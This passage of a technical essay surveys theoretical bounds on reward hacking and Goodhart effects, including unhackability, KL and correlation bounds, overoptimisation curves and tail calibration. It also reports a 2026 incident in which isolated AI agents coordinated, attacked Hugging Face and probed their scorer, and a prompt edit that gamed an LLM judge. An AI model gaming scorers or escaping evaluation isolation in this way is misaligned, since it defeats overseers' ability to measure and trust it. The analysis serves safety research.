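Wang and Huang say their result shows that reward hacking is a structural equilibrium, not a fixable bug. That claim is too strong for a learner that is still improving, because the model fixes total effort and assumes that work on one aspect does nothing for the others. If total effort rises to 250 units with the same split, clarity returns to 7.07 and accuracy is far higher. In training, skills also often carry over from one aspect to another. The model gives good reason to expect unscored qualities to lag, but not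 to expect them always to decline.

They also argue that agents with many tools are harder to evaluate, because each interacting pair of tools adds another thing that can go wrong. If a tenth of all pairs interact, there are at least 14.5 aspects of quality with 10 tools and at least 595 with 100. An evaluation that covers one aspect per tool would then cover at most 69% of them with 10 tools and at most 17% with 100.

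### Unhackable rewards

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, set a much stricter standard than a cap on overstatement. They compare policies, which are rules for choosing actions. Write J for the expected reward of a policy. A proxy is hackable if there are two policies π and π′ for which

J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′)

If no such pair exists, the proxy is unhackable, and raising it can never lower the true reward.

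Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth a true reward of 1. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because the robot then prefers cleaning the attic alone (true reward 1) to cleaning the other two rooms (true reward 2). If the proxy rewards both the attic and the bedroom, no such reversal is possible, because the kitchen, the only room left out, is worth no more than either of them.

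That second proxy fails once the robot may act at random. Cleaning only the attic has a proxy reward of 1 and a true reward of 1. Cleaning the kitchen for certain and the bedroom with probability 0.9 has a proxy reward of 0.9 and a true reward of 1.9. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that, over the set of all policies, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is the same for every policy.

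The reason is easiest to see for a robot that can toss a biased coin at the start to choose between two policies. If two rewards never rank a pair of policies in opposite orders, some policy is best by both rewards and another is worst by both. Tossing a coin to choose between these two can produce any expected reward in between. So for any other policy, one bias of the coin matches its true reward and one matches its proxy reward. If these biases differed, a bias halfway between them would beat the policy on one reward and lose to it on the other. The two biases must therefore be equal for every policy, so both rewards rank all policies alike. By contrast, Skalse and colleagues show that less trivial unhackable proxies always exist over a finite set of policies.

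A panel is rarely unhackable with respect to its audit distribution, since sampling error easily reverses the order of two models with similar losses. The 2Δ theorem allows such reversals only when the measured gain is at most 2Δ.

Skalse and colleagues say their definition is arguably too strict, and suggest ignoring reversals in which the true rewards differ by no more than some tolerance ε. They leave this for future work, but the 2Δ theorem provides it for a panel and its audit distribution, with ε = 2Δ. If the panel prefers one model to another, the preferred model can't be worse by more than 2Δ.

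Unhackability depends on how a signal ranks models, whereas the budget concerns the size of the reward. A signal that reports twice the true improvement ranks every pair of models correctly, so it is unhackable, but it overstates progress by 100%.

In *Correlated Proxies* (2024), Laidlaw and colleagues call unhackability "clearly too restrictive" and argue that a definition of reward hacking needs a threshold for the true reward. As *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) states it, their definition applies to proxies that correlate with the true reward under a reference policy. Such a proxy is hackable if the policy that maximises it has a lower true reward than the reference policy. With the starting model as the reference, a total reward above 2Δ rules out this outcome on the audit distribution, but not for the goal.

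### Is Goodhart's law about approximation at all?

The blog post *Bounding Goodhart’s Law* contains a more general relative of the 2Δ theorem. Let V be the true value of an option and V̂ its proxy value, and suppose that these never differ by more than ε. Let a be the option with the highest true value and b the one with the highest proxy value. Then:

V(a) − V(b) = [V(a) − V̂(a)] + [V̂(a) − V̂(b)] + [V̂(b) − V(b)] ≤ ε + 0 + ε

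The middle bracket can't be positive because b has the highest proxy value. Someone who optimises the proxy as hard as possible therefore loses at most 2ε.

Some critics use this calculation to argue that such bounds don't address the most important failures. If a proxy that is close to the goal everywhere does little harm, then the serious harm must come from proxies that are close to it only in familiar situations. These critics therefore attribute Goodhart failures to poor generalisation rather than poor approximation. For example, the number of dead cobras was a reasonable proxy for reducing the cobra population until people began farming cobras.

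The critics' contrast doesn't hold for the step from panel to audit. A network that memorises 24 cases has failed to generalise, and Δ measures that failure. The critics are right that keeping Δ small is the hard part, and that the theorem doesn't do this. They are also right about the step from audit to goal, because no theorem limits how far the hospital's exam questions can diverge from what patients ask.

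In a comment on the post, Abram Demski raises a related worry that uniform bounds seem very unrealistic in many cases. He finds it more plausible that a proxy's error is low on average over the plans people might think of, but very high in a few cases where the proxy fails entirely. Suppose a proxy is exact for 9,999 plans out of 10,000 and overrates one worthless plan by 100 points, which is more than any other plan is worth. Its average error is 0.01 points, but an optimiser will choose the worthless plan.

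The worry has less force for a random panel, because there the uniform bound follows from drawing the cases independently, limiting the loss and counting the models, not from an assumption about the world. Some models may well score better on the panel than their true performance warrants, but Δ already accounts for them if the payer has counted them.

Suppose a model gives disastrous advice on one audit question in 100,000. A panel of 10,000 has a 90% chance of containing no such question. The budget still holds, because the loss is at most 4.605 nats per case, so these questions add less than 0.00005 nats to the average. But the hospital may care far more about one disaster than about the average, and average log-loss doesn't reflect that. The harm then counts as part of the audit-goal gap, even though the questions were in the audit distribution.

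Mittal and Gupta can reply that these objections address a claim they don't make. In their ethics statement, they deny that the audit necessarily captures everything a deployer cares about, and they name overclaiming as the main risk to society. That reply is fair for the theorem, but they are less careful elsewhere. Their introduction lists stream scoring, clipping, validation overfitting and excessive model capacity as "the Goodhart channels that matter" for self-improving systems. The list omits a poorly chosen audit, which accounts for nine tenths of the overstatement in the hospital example.

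### When the seal breaks

The theorem also takes the seal for granted. Whether the seal holds depends on permissions, networks and people, and someone has to check it.

In July 2026, OpenAI agents being tested on their hacking ability attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, a report for the evaluation organisation METR, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 agents meant to be isolated had communicated with one another, and that about 700 had joined the attack. The agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, not to steal the answers. The isolation clearly failed, but the details deserve some caution because Wijk and colleagues had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable.

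Hiding the test cases would not have been enough here, because the agents focused on the scorer. The damage depends on what a learner can access. If it reads the cases, it can memorise them, and the reward excess can become as large as the loss allows. If it learns the scorer's quirks, it can produce answers that score well on every case but help nobody, which widens the audit-goal gap without creating any reward excess. If it alters the scorer, the recorded figures are no longer panel losses, and we can't calculate either the excess or the gap from them.

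Wang and Huang conjecture that above some level of capability, agents will move from gaming an evaluation to degrading it. They offer only a partial formal analysis, and one incident can't establish a threshold. But the incident does show that anyone who rewards an agent on the assumption that its evaluation is sealed against tampering should also test that assumption.

### Where to spend the next test cases

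The qualitative accounts are most useful before anyone computes a budget, because they help identify what to check. For the hospital, extremal failure is a reason to check whether staff now give the model different questions, and causal failure is a reason to ask whether the model gained medical knowledge or exam technique. But the hospital can't use a list of mechanisms to estimate whether the problem accounts for half a point or nine. The budget puts a number on one part of the problem, so the hospital can at least see when that part is no longer the main concern.

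Doubling the exam panel to 20,000 questions would reduce the hospital's budget from 4.6 to 3.3 points. Suppose the hospital instead pays doctors to grade the first and last models' answers to 400 real patients' questions, none of which influenced training. If the two models differ in correctness on 20% of the questions, the standard error of the gain is 2.2 points. A measured gain of 2 points would then put the true gain for patients between about −2 and 6 points. This whole range is below the 7.4 points certified using the exam panel.

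## Bounds on the gap between proxy and goal

After training, the hospital can estimate its audit-goal gap from doctors' grades for 400 patients' questions. Several theorems instead bound the gap, or the damage it can do, using quantities such as how far the model's behaviour has moved. Each theorem requires an assumption about how the audit score relates to the goal, and more exam questions can't confirm that assumption.

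Most of these results compare two scores for the same answer, so they don't cover the difference between exam questions and patients' questions. Suppose instead that the hospital audits its model on patients' questions, and an automatic grader gives each answer a score from 0 to 1. The goal is the score a doctor would give, and the proxy is the grader's score. An answer's proxy error is the grader's score minus the doctor's. The audit-goal gap is then the change in average proxy error from the first model to the last.

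### When behaviour changes only a little

A model that still gives nearly the same answers as before can't have found many new ways to fool the grader. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, states this as a bound. If the proxy error of every possible answer lies in an interval of width M, then

audit-goal gap ≤ M · √(KL/2)

KL is the divergence of the last model's answers from the first model's, averaged over questions and measured in nats.

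The proof starts by adding a constant to the proxy error so that it lies between 0 and M, which doesn't affect how much its average changes. The average can then rise only through answers that have become more likely, and each of these contributes at most M times its increase in probability. Those increases add up to V, the total variation distance between the two models, so the gap is at most M · V. Pinsker's inequality then gives V ≤ √(KL/2).

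The result has the same form as the mutual-information bound on the average reward excess, R · √(I/(2n)), and the same argument would prove it.

The hospital can estimate KL by sampling answers from the last model and comparing the probabilities the two models assign to them. M is harder to establish because the interval must contain the error for every answer the model could give. Two scores between 0 and 1 can differ by up to 1 in either direction, so without further knowledge M is 2.

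With M = 2, the bound can't show that patients benefited. V limits the change in any score between 0 and 1, so the audit gain is at most V, while the bound allows a gap of at least 2V. The bound can certify an improvement only if M is below 1. If the hospital somehow knew that the grader was always within 0.1 of the doctor, M would be 0.2. A KL of 0.5 nats would then limit V to 0.5 and the gap to 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1, or 10 points on a 100-point scale. Without a limit on KL, the gap could be 20 points.

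Best-of-n selection optimises a proxy without any training. The model writes n answers and the system returns the one with the highest proxy score. The KL divergence of the returned answers from the original model is at most ln n − (n − 1)/n, a result Wahi takes from Beirami and colleagues. One can also calculate the largest possible V directly, as (1 − 1/n) · n^(−1/(n−1)).

| n | Largest KL (nats) | Pinsker's limit on the gap | Direct limit on the gap |
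|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.19 | 0.31 M | 0.25 M |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.56 M | 0.47 M |
| 16 | 1.84 | 0.96 M | 0.78 M |
| 20 | 2.05 | 1.01 M | 0.81 M |
| 64 | 3.17 | 1.26 M | 0.92 M |

The gap cannot exceed M, so Pinsker's bound adds no information from n = 20 onwards. The direct calculation always gives a bound below M, but at n = 64 that bound is still 92% of M.

A larger KL allows a larger gap but doesn't guarantee one. In Wahi's counterexample, a model chooses among three outputs with equal probability. All three are worthless, but the proxy gives the second a score of 1. Changing the probabilities to 70%, 15% and 15% gives a KL of 0.28 nats and lowers the average proxy error from 0.33 to 0.15. Instead raising the second output's probability to 40% and lowering the third's by the same amount gives a KL of only 0.013 nats but raises the error to 0.40.

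Limiting the length of a prompt edit does not limit KL. Wahi reports that in a production system, a single prompt change that adopted a judge's preferred vocabulary raised the judge's pass rate for explanations from 23.1% to 80.0%, but did not change the system's precision in finding defects. If those pass rates are accurate, the total variation distance V was at least 0.569, so by Pinsker's inequality the KL divergence was at least 0.65 nats, however short the edit was.

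### Fitted curves for overoptimisation

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and a language model is trained to score well on the reward model. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how the true reward changes during this last stage. Collecting enough human comparisons would have been expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people, which means the "true" reward is also a model's score. They then trained reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on its labels for 100,000 pairs of answers.

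With d for √KL, they fitted these curves to the gain in true reward:

best-of-n: d · (α − β·d)

reinforcement learning: d · (α − β·ln d)

The constants α and β depend on the proxy and the method. Both curves rise and then fall. For best-of-n, the gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and falls back to zero at twice that distance, or four times the KL. With made-up values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, the peak is at a KL of 6.25 nats, or about n = 1,400. For reinforcement learning, the gain falls back to zero at about 7.4 times the peak's KL.

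The best evidence for the curves comes from a test in which Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, then used it to predict results up to n = 60,000. They also found that reinforcement learning uses far more KL than best-of-n for the same amount of optimisation, so a KL limit that is safe for one method may be wrong for the other. A KL penalty during training had the same effect on true reward as stopping early.

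*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) extended the result to methods that train on comparisons without a separate reward model. It used GPT-4's judgements as the true reward and found that the curve from reinforcement learning fit the data with half the error of a quadratic.

These curves record past measurements and do not bound the gap. Fitting α and β requires measuring the true reward, and a payer who can do that can watch for its peak instead. The experiments also measure only how a copy of a scorer differs from the original. As Gao and colleagues acknowledge, this leaves out any mismatch between the labels and what people want.

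More comparisons do help with the first problem, though slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, model the true rewards of possible answers as independent normal draws with standard deviation σ. Each answer is suitable for a given prompt with probability p. Whatever method the learner uses, m comparisons then allow a gain of at most

σ · √(2 · min(KL, ln(1 + 2pm)))

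With p = 1%, the ceiling is 2.9σ for 3,000 comparisons and 4.2σ for 300,000, so a hundredfold increase in data raises it by 45%. The formula is also a rough guide to how far to optimise, because a KL much above ln(1 + 2pm) can do damage without raising the ceiling.

Aouad and colleagues tested this with a 70-billion-parameter model as the true reward and up to 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy with noiseless labels, the predicted growth proportional to √(ln m) explained 99.2% of the variance in peak reward, compared with 99.0% for ln m and 57.1% for m. Returns therefore diminish sharply, but for this proxy the data barely distinguish √(ln m) from ln m.

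### A geometric rule for when to stop

Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues explain the rise and fall of true reward geometrically in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2024). They represent each policy by how often it takes each action in each situation, which makes it a point in a many-dimensional solid with flat faces. Each reward function is a direction in that space, and expected reward rises steadily along it. In Aouad and colleagues' summary, the best policies for proxy and goal diverge once optimisation reaches a face where the two rewards disagree.

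In two dimensions, suppose the proxy points due east and the goal points somewhere within 30° of east. Walking east raises both. A learner that hits a wall slides along it in whichever direction still leads east. If the wall turns the learner to 50° north of east, the goal could at worst point 30° south of east, which is 80° from the direction of travel, so the true reward still rises. If the next wall turns the learner to 70° north of east, the goal could be 100° from the direction of travel, and the true reward might fall.

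The learner should therefore stop before its direction is more than 60° from the proxy's. In general, if the angle between proxy and goal is at most θ, the true reward can't fall as long as

proxy gain per unit of distance ≥ sin θ × (proxy gain per unit of distance when moving freely)

With θ = 30°, the learner can continue while each step increases the proxy by at least half as much as it would without walls. Because the learner follows the steepest available path, its proxy gain per unit of distance never increases, so it would not reach a safer stretch by continuing past the stopping point.

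The rule requires only an upper limit on θ, not the true reward. If that limit is too low, the protection fails, and if it is too high, the learner stops early and misses further improvement. A language model has too many possible answers for anyone to write down the solid, so for language models the rule is more useful as an explanation than as a procedure.

### Correlation under the starting policy

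A payer can at least measure the correlation between proxy and goal, by collecting both scores for a sample of the starting model's answers. *Correlated Proxies* turns this into a lower bound on true improvement. If r is the correlation (assumed positive), and each gain is in standard deviations of the corresponding reward under the starting policy, then

true gain ≥ (1/r) · [proxy gain − √((1 − r²) · χ²)]

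Here χ² is another measure of how far behaviour has moved. It is one less than the average, under the new policy, of the ratio of each action's new probability to its old probability in the same situation.

The bound comes from writing the standardised proxy as r times the true reward plus √(1 − r²) times a remainder. Under the starting policy, the remainder is uncorrelated with the true reward and has a standard deviation of 1. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, its average can rise by at most √χ², so it can add at most √(1 − r²)√χ² to the proxy's gain. Subtracting this amount from the proxy's gain and dividing by r gives the bound.

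The same inequality limits the proxy gain to √χ². The guarantee is therefore positive only if the policy achieves more than a fraction √(1 − r²) of the largest proxy gain possible at that distance. This condition has the same form as the stopping rule, because the correlation r is the cosine of an angle and √(1 − r²) is its sine. Unlike the stopping rule, this bound applies to the total change from the starting policy and weights situations by how often they occur under that policy.

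For best-of-n, χ² is at most (n − 1)²/(2n − 1). If proxy scores for each question are normally distributed with the same mean and spread, and r = 0.8, the bounds are as follows.

| n | Proxy gain | Largest loss to the remainder | Guaranteed true gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.35 | 0.27 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 0.80 | 0.45 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 1.62 | 0.19 |
| 22 | 1.91 | 1.92 | none |

If the proxy and the true reward were jointly normal, the real gain would be 0.8 times the proxy gain and would keep rising. The guarantee stops holding because a correlation of 0.8 is also compatible with much lower true reward among the top-scoring answers.

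### When the error has a heavy tail

The KL bound requires the proxy error to stay within a finite interval. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, show that when it doesn't, a policy can have an arbitrarily high average proxy reward with a KL arbitrarily close to zero. Such policies exist if the starting model's proxy reward is heavy-tailed, meaning that for every positive c, its probability of exceeding t is larger than e^(−ct) once t is large enough.

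If the proxy reward exceeds t with probability 1/t² under the original policy, a new policy that raises the chance of exceeding 1,000 from one in a million to 1% gains about 20 in average reward, with a KL divergence from the original of only 0.08 nats. Raising the chance of exceeding 100,000 to 0.01% gains about the same with only 0.0013 nats, so the same gain requires less divergence when it comes from more extreme rewards. If the probability were e^(−t) instead, raising either chance to the same level would gain about 10 and require about 10 nats.

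If the error in the proxy is heavy-tailed and the true reward is light-tailed, a policy can earn arbitrarily high proxy reward with little KL divergence from the starting model, yet be no better for people than that model. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart. They also prove that if error and true reward are independent and both light-tailed, and the true reward has no upper limit, then relaxing the KL penalty makes the true reward grow without limit. They acknowledge that independence probably fails in practice.

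Their tests of two reward models found little sign of heavy tails. In one model, they searched for nonsensical inputs with very high scores. A policy that produced the best of these 1% of the time would use 13.35 nats to gain only 0.026 in reward. The theorem shows that bad policies exist close to the starting model, but it doesn't show that training will find them. A payer can remove the incentive to chase extreme scores by capping the score, as a pass/fail audit does. But M also depends on how much harm an answer can do, which the cap doesn't limit.

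### Checking the top of the score range

Best-of-n depends heavily on the answers with the highest proxy scores, which an overall correlation hardly reflects. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, express this through a calibration curve Q(u), the average true reward of answers at proxy rank u, where u runs from 0 for the lowest score to 1 for the highest. The expected true reward of best-of-n is

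the integral of Q(u) · n · u^(n−1) from 0 to 1

At n = 64, about half of the weight is in the top 1% of ranks. True reward can fall as n increases only if Q falls somewhere, and for large n, Q must fall near the top ranks.

When the true reward is bounded and the proxy adds independent noise to it, the noise's tail determines how the true reward of the selected answer changes as n grows. With normal noise, it keeps rising. With Laplace noise, whose tail shrinks exponentially, it levels off. With a heavier tail, the highest scores come almost entirely from noise, and the true reward returns to the average for a random answer. It can fall below that average if the noise is instead greatest for bad answers, because the highest scorers are then mostly bad.

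Gui and colleagues also prove that if two calibration curves agree except in the top fraction x of ranks, their best-of-n results differ by at most 1 − (1 − x)ⁿ times the range of the true reward. A defect confined to the top 0.1% of ranks can therefore lower the true reward by at most 1% of its range at n = 10, but by up to 63% at n = 1,000. A test with 32 answers per question can miss such a defect, so it can't show what would happen with 1,000.

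Tests of the idea covered 162 synthetic settings and public data for 13 reward models. The public data had 32 answers per question on five tasks where a program can check the answers. In six of the 65 combinations of model and task, the top eighth of answers by proxy score was worse than average. All six were on the same Python programming task. On that task, correctness with one reward model peaked at n = 2 and fell 5.9 points by n = 32, while three others lowered correctness at any n above 1.

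For a practical test, they split the questions in half, used one half to look for a bad top and choose a cap on n, and checked the cap on the other half. Tail calibration predicted where a cap would help with an AUC of 0.983 (1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance). Ordinary ranking accuracy scored 0.972, a difference within sampling error. The cap gained 9.2 points on the six bad combinations, but a softer selection rule gained almost the same. There were only nine clear successes in 130 half-samples, eight of them from programming, so these data can't show that tail calibration is the better warning sign. Unlike ranking accuracy, though, tail calibration also indicates which values of n are at risk.

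Unlike the KL bound, this method requires true scores for a pool of answers. The hospital would need doctors to grade answers, mostly the ones its grader scores highest.

### How much a proxy must contain about the goal

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, consider an agent that knows its environment and pursues a proxy as far as possible. They calculate how many bits of information about the goal the proxy must contain to keep the expected true reward above a safety threshold v:

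bits ≥ (1/q) · [v · log₂(v/w) + (1 − v) · log₂((1 − v)/(1 − w))]

The number w is the mean true reward that the agent would achieve by pursuing a proxy unrelated to the goal, plus half a standard deviation. The number q is the probability that a capable agent could bring about a particular outcome, averaged over possible environments, for the outcome where this average is highest.

With v = 0.5 and w = 0.01, the bracket is 2.3 bits. If q is one in a million, the proxy needs at least 2.3 million bits. A yes-or-no comparison supplies at most one bit, so this takes at least 2.3 million comparisons. The number is so large because any one safe outcome will probably be out of reach, so the proxy has to cover about 1/q alternatives.

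The theorem assumes that the value of one outcome is independent of the value of any other. This is a strong assumption, since people who dislike one power cut will dislike most others. Marklund and colleagues relax it by sorting outcomes into groups of equal value and redefining q as the chance of reaching some outcome in a group. They argue that q stays tiny, but they assume that the outcomes in a group are either all reachable or all unreachable.

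If outcomes were instead reachable independently, at least one of a million outcomes with a one-in-a-million chance each would be reachable 63% of the time, and the requirement would fall from 2.3 million bits to 3.7 bits. How much the result matters in practice therefore depends on how well knowledge of the goal generalises, and on whether an agent blocked from one good outcome can usually find a similar one.

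They also prove that even a proxy with very little information can help if the agent optimises it weakly enough. For any limit on the number of bits, there is some proxy and some strength of optimisation that beats the best policy chosen without information, unless all such policies are equally good. The proof doesn't include a method for finding that strength.

### Comparing and combining the bounds

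| Result | Source of error | Main assumption | What it limits | Does more data help? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2Δ budget | Finite panel | Sealed panel, with every reachable model counted | Reward excess | Yes, more test cases |
| KL bound | Wrong scores for some answers | Every error lies in an interval of width M | Audit-goal gap | Only to estimate KL |
| Overoptimisation curves | Imperfect copy of a scorer | The fitted shape continues | Nothing; they predict true reward | Yes, more comparisons |
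| Comparison ceiling | Too few comparisons | Independent, normally distributed true rewards | True gain, from above | Yes, but slowly |
| Geometric stopping rule | Proxy and goal point in different directions | The angle between them is at most θ | Rules out a fall in true reward | Only true scores, to estimate θ |
| Correlation bound | Part of the proxy unrelated to the goal | Known correlation under the starting policy | True gain, from below | Only true scores, to estimate r |
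| Heavy-tail result | Rare, extreme errors | Heavy-tailed proxy reward | Nothing; it shows that a KL limit can fail | No |
| Tail calibration | Errors among top-scoring answers | True scores for a pool of answers | Effect of unseen defects at a given n | Yes, more true scores |
| Bits of specification | Missing information about the goal | Unrelated outcomes and a perfect optimiser | Information needed, from below | Only data about the goal |

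The 2Δ budget of Mittal and Gupta and the KL bound can be added, because one limits the reward excess and the other the audit-goal gap:

total reward − improvement in what people want ≤ 2Δ + M · √(KL/2)

This sum is valid only if both bounds cover the same first and last models, and the audit and the goal use the same questions and the same units. The audit score must also be an average over the answers a model gives. Log-loss on a known correct answer doesn't qualify, because it depends on the probability the model gives that answer, not on a score for the answer it produces. If the payer estimates KL from a sample, the estimate needs an allowance for error, and the chance that the error exceeds this allowance adds to δ.

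Suppose the hospital's 2Δ is 4.6 points, as before. With M = 0.2 and KL = 0.5 nats, the gap adds at most 10 more. A measured gain of 20 points would then prove that doctors' grades rose by at least 5.4 points. The weakest assumption is the value of M. If the grader overrates even one kind of answer by much more than 0.1, the guarantee no longer holds, and no random sample of doctors' grades can rule out such an error.

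The payer can combine the 2Δ budget with the correlation bound in a similar way, by subtracting 2Δ from the measured gain before using it as the proxy gain. The bound then divides 2Δ by r, like the other terms, so sampling error has a larger effect when the correlation is weaker. The KL and correlation bounds cover the same gap, so adding them would be a mistake. A payer who can justify both should use whichever guarantees more true improvement.
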